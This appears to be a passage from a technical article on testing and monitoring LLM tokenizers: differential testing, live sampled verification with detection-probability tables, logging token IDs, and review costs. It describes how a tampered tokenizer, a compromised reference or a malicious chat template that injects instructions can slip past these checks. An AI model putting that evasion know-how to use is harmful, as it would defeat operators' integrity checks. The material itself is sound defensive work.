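Longer tests reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Before llama.cpp accepted the Smaug label, bartowski1182 compared the program's output with Hugging Face's on WikiText, a large collection of Wikipedia text, and found no differences. Georgi Gerganov, llama.cpp's founder, warned that passing this test "does not guarantee correctness". About two days later, bartowski1182 found the begin-of-text problem.

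A project can also leave out a test that its software fails. In the 2024 script, the developers disabled a short Vietnamese test with the comment "llama-bpe fails on this". The 2026 copy includes the test again.

### Comparing two tokenizers on billions of inputs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports every difference. Zhang and Cao used it to check TokTier, their fast tokenization service, against Hugging Face's tokenizer. They examined 17 tokenizer families, made about 15 billion checks of how text was split, and replayed more than 93,000 steps from coding agents. The final versions produced no mismatches.

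They compared chunks as well as IDs, because the IDs can be right even when the split is wrong. If a faulty rule cuts a chunk in two at a point that no BPE merge crosses, the two halves produce the same IDs as the whole chunk. The error doesn't change the IDs until a text has a possible merge across the cut, but comparing the chunks reveals it immediately.

One such comparison exposed a fault in TokTier that could join two chunks by mistake, and a six-character input was enough to trigger it. Smaller sets of artificial text had missed the fault, but a test with a million mixed inputs revealed it within a minute. Artificial text doesn't cover every case, as the outdated Unicode tables showed, so the researchers also used 12.4 terabytes of real text.

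A testing program can have faults too, so Zhang and Cao checked theirs before relying on it. It agreed with the unmodified reference tokenizer on 3.7 million documents and caught all the errors they planted.

The right reference tokenizer is not always obvious. According to a note in llama.cpp's *test tokenizer random*, Hugging Face's tokenizer and SentencePiece encode long runs of spaces differently for Gemma. Hugging Face's version uses a token for 16 spaces even though the vocabulary has longer ones. The llama.cpp developers matched SentencePiece, so a comparison with Hugging Face's tokenizer would report a fault in llama.cpp. The reference should be the tokenizer used to prepare the training data, which outsiders may have to ask the model's developer to identify.

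### A bug that appeared only after a long input

Zhang and Cao also found a bug in another project's tokenizer, which they describe as widely deployed. Ordinary differential tests could not detect it. After the tokenizer had encoded a text of at least 4,096 characters, it could return different token IDs for a longer text that began the same way. The number of IDs stayed the same, so checking the token count would not reveal the error.

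Coding agents create these conditions when they resend a growing transcript. When the researchers replayed such sessions, 39 of the 40 they sampled contained wrong IDs. Yet every test that started the tokenizer in a fresh process passed, because such a process has no earlier input to affect the result. The researchers compared five implementations to find which one was wrong, then reported the bug to its developers.

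The bug was an accident, but an attacker could also alter a library so that it misbehaves only after many requests. Tests that restart the library for each input would not detect this. Testing should therefore include long sessions in a single process, and operators need a way to check the tokenizer while it is in use.

### Checking a sample of live requests

TokTier's verifier re-encodes the text of a random sample of requests with the reference tokenizer and saves any mismatch for investigation. It runs in the background, so users do not have to wait for the result, but the model may already have answered from the wrong token IDs by the time a mismatch is found.

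To test the verifier, Zhang and Cao put 434 faults into 2,999 requests. They replaced, deleted, duplicated or swapped token IDs, or split the end of a text differently without changing the number of tokens. With 10% sampling, the verifier checked 39 of the faulty requests and caught them all, but the other 395 went through unchecked. It also checked 265 correct requests and raised no false alarms.

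If the verifier checks a share *s* of requests at random, each faulty request has a chance of 1 − *s* of escaping. The chance of detecting the problem within *n* faulty requests is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

With *s* = 5%, the chance is 48.7% after 13 faulty requests and 51.2% after 14, and it reaches 90% after 45. In Zhang and Cao's experiment, half of the problems were detected within 13 faulty requests and 90% within 42, close to the formula's predictions.

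| Share of requests checked | Faulty requests for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |

These numbers include only faulty requests. If a fault affects one request in a million, a service that checks 5% of its requests must handle about 14 million to have an even chance of finding it. Sampling works well for faults like the history-dependent bug, which affected nearly every long session. It is a poor defence against an edit aimed at one rare phrase, because the first request containing that phrase has a 95% chance of going unchecked.

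The formula also holds only if the verifier keeps up with the samples. TokTier's verifier skips samples when it falls behind, which lowers the real value of *s*, but it counts the skipped samples so the operator can see the problem.

### When the reference is wrong too

Comparing a tokenizer with a reference won't reveal tampering if someone has altered the reference in the same way. If the server and the verifier both load a `tokenizer.json` that gives "deny" the ID for "allow", their token IDs will match on every request. The same happens if both use a compromised library.

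The reference copy should come from a pinned revision whose hash the operator has checked, and it should be stored where the serving machine cannot write to it. A list of expected IDs from an earlier, trusted version adds some protection, because later changes to the tokenizer do not alter the list. Checking the vocabulary itself requires no sample text, because a program can compare every entry, including the text that each ID decodes to, with a trusted copy.

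Comparing tokenizers does not detect a malicious chat template. If the template adds an instruction before tokenization, both tokenizers will encode the instruction correctly. To detect the added instruction, the operator has to run a trusted copy of the template on the same messages and compare the strings that the two templates produce.

### Logging token IDs

NVIDIA warns that logs of the visible conversation alone may not be enough to explain the effects of a tampered tokenizer. A useful record contains the original messages, the string the template produced, the input and output IDs, the text the user saw, and the hashes of the tokenizer files.

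Token IDs take about as much space as English text, since a 32-bit ID takes four bytes and a token represents about four bytes of text, according to tiktoken's documentation. Logs of coding agents are larger because each call resends earlier context. In one set of sessions that Zhang and Cao analysed, the median call had 126,180 tokens of earlier context and 857 new ones. Recording all the IDs would take about half a megabyte per call, while recording only the new ones would take about 3.4 kilobytes.

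However, new text can change the tokens just before it, so appending the new IDs to the old record could produce a sequence that the model never received. The operator can instead record the position of the first changed ID, all IDs from that position onward, and a hash of the full list to check the reconstruction.

Logs of IDs need the same privacy protection as logs of text, because anyone with the vocabulary can decode them.

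### Reviewing changes, and what the checks cost

A pinned tokenizer stays safe only if someone examines each update before accepting it, and the hub doesn't make this easy. The commit page for the Gemma change shows only the old and new hashes, the two file sizes and a one-line explanation, so a reviewer has to download both versions and compare them to see what changed.

A program can list the vocabulary entries changed by a tokenizer update, but a person has to read changes to a template. Changes to normalization and splitting rules are hard to judge by reading, so the reviewer should also run the old and new versions on a large collection of text in the languages the application serves.

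| Measure | Cost of running it | Cost in staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning files and checking hashes | usually under a second per start | reviewing each update |
| Verifying signatures | similar | managing trusted keys |
| A fingerprint | encoding one short text | adding each new tokenizer |
| Comparison on WikiText | about 14 seconds for llama.cpp's part in one test | investigating differences |
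| Checking 5% of live requests | about 11 milliseconds of processor time per request on average | maintaining a trusted reference |
| Logging IDs | about four bytes per token | protecting and deleting logs |

The figure for live checks is based on Zhang and Cao's measurements, in which Hugging Face's tokenizer took an average of 228 milliseconds per request for their coding agents. Checking 5% of requests would therefore add an average of about 11 milliseconds of processor time per request. For 1,000 GPUs that each complete one request every two seconds, this comes to about six processor cores, compared with 114 for checking every request. Ordinary chat messages are much shorter and would take far less processor time.

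Someone who runs one model at home probably only needs to pin the revision and compare the tokenizer files with the original developer's. A company whose agents can spend money or run commands has good reason to log token IDs and check live requests as well. If it has the resources to check every request that leads to such an action, it should do so before the action, because a background check might find the error too late.
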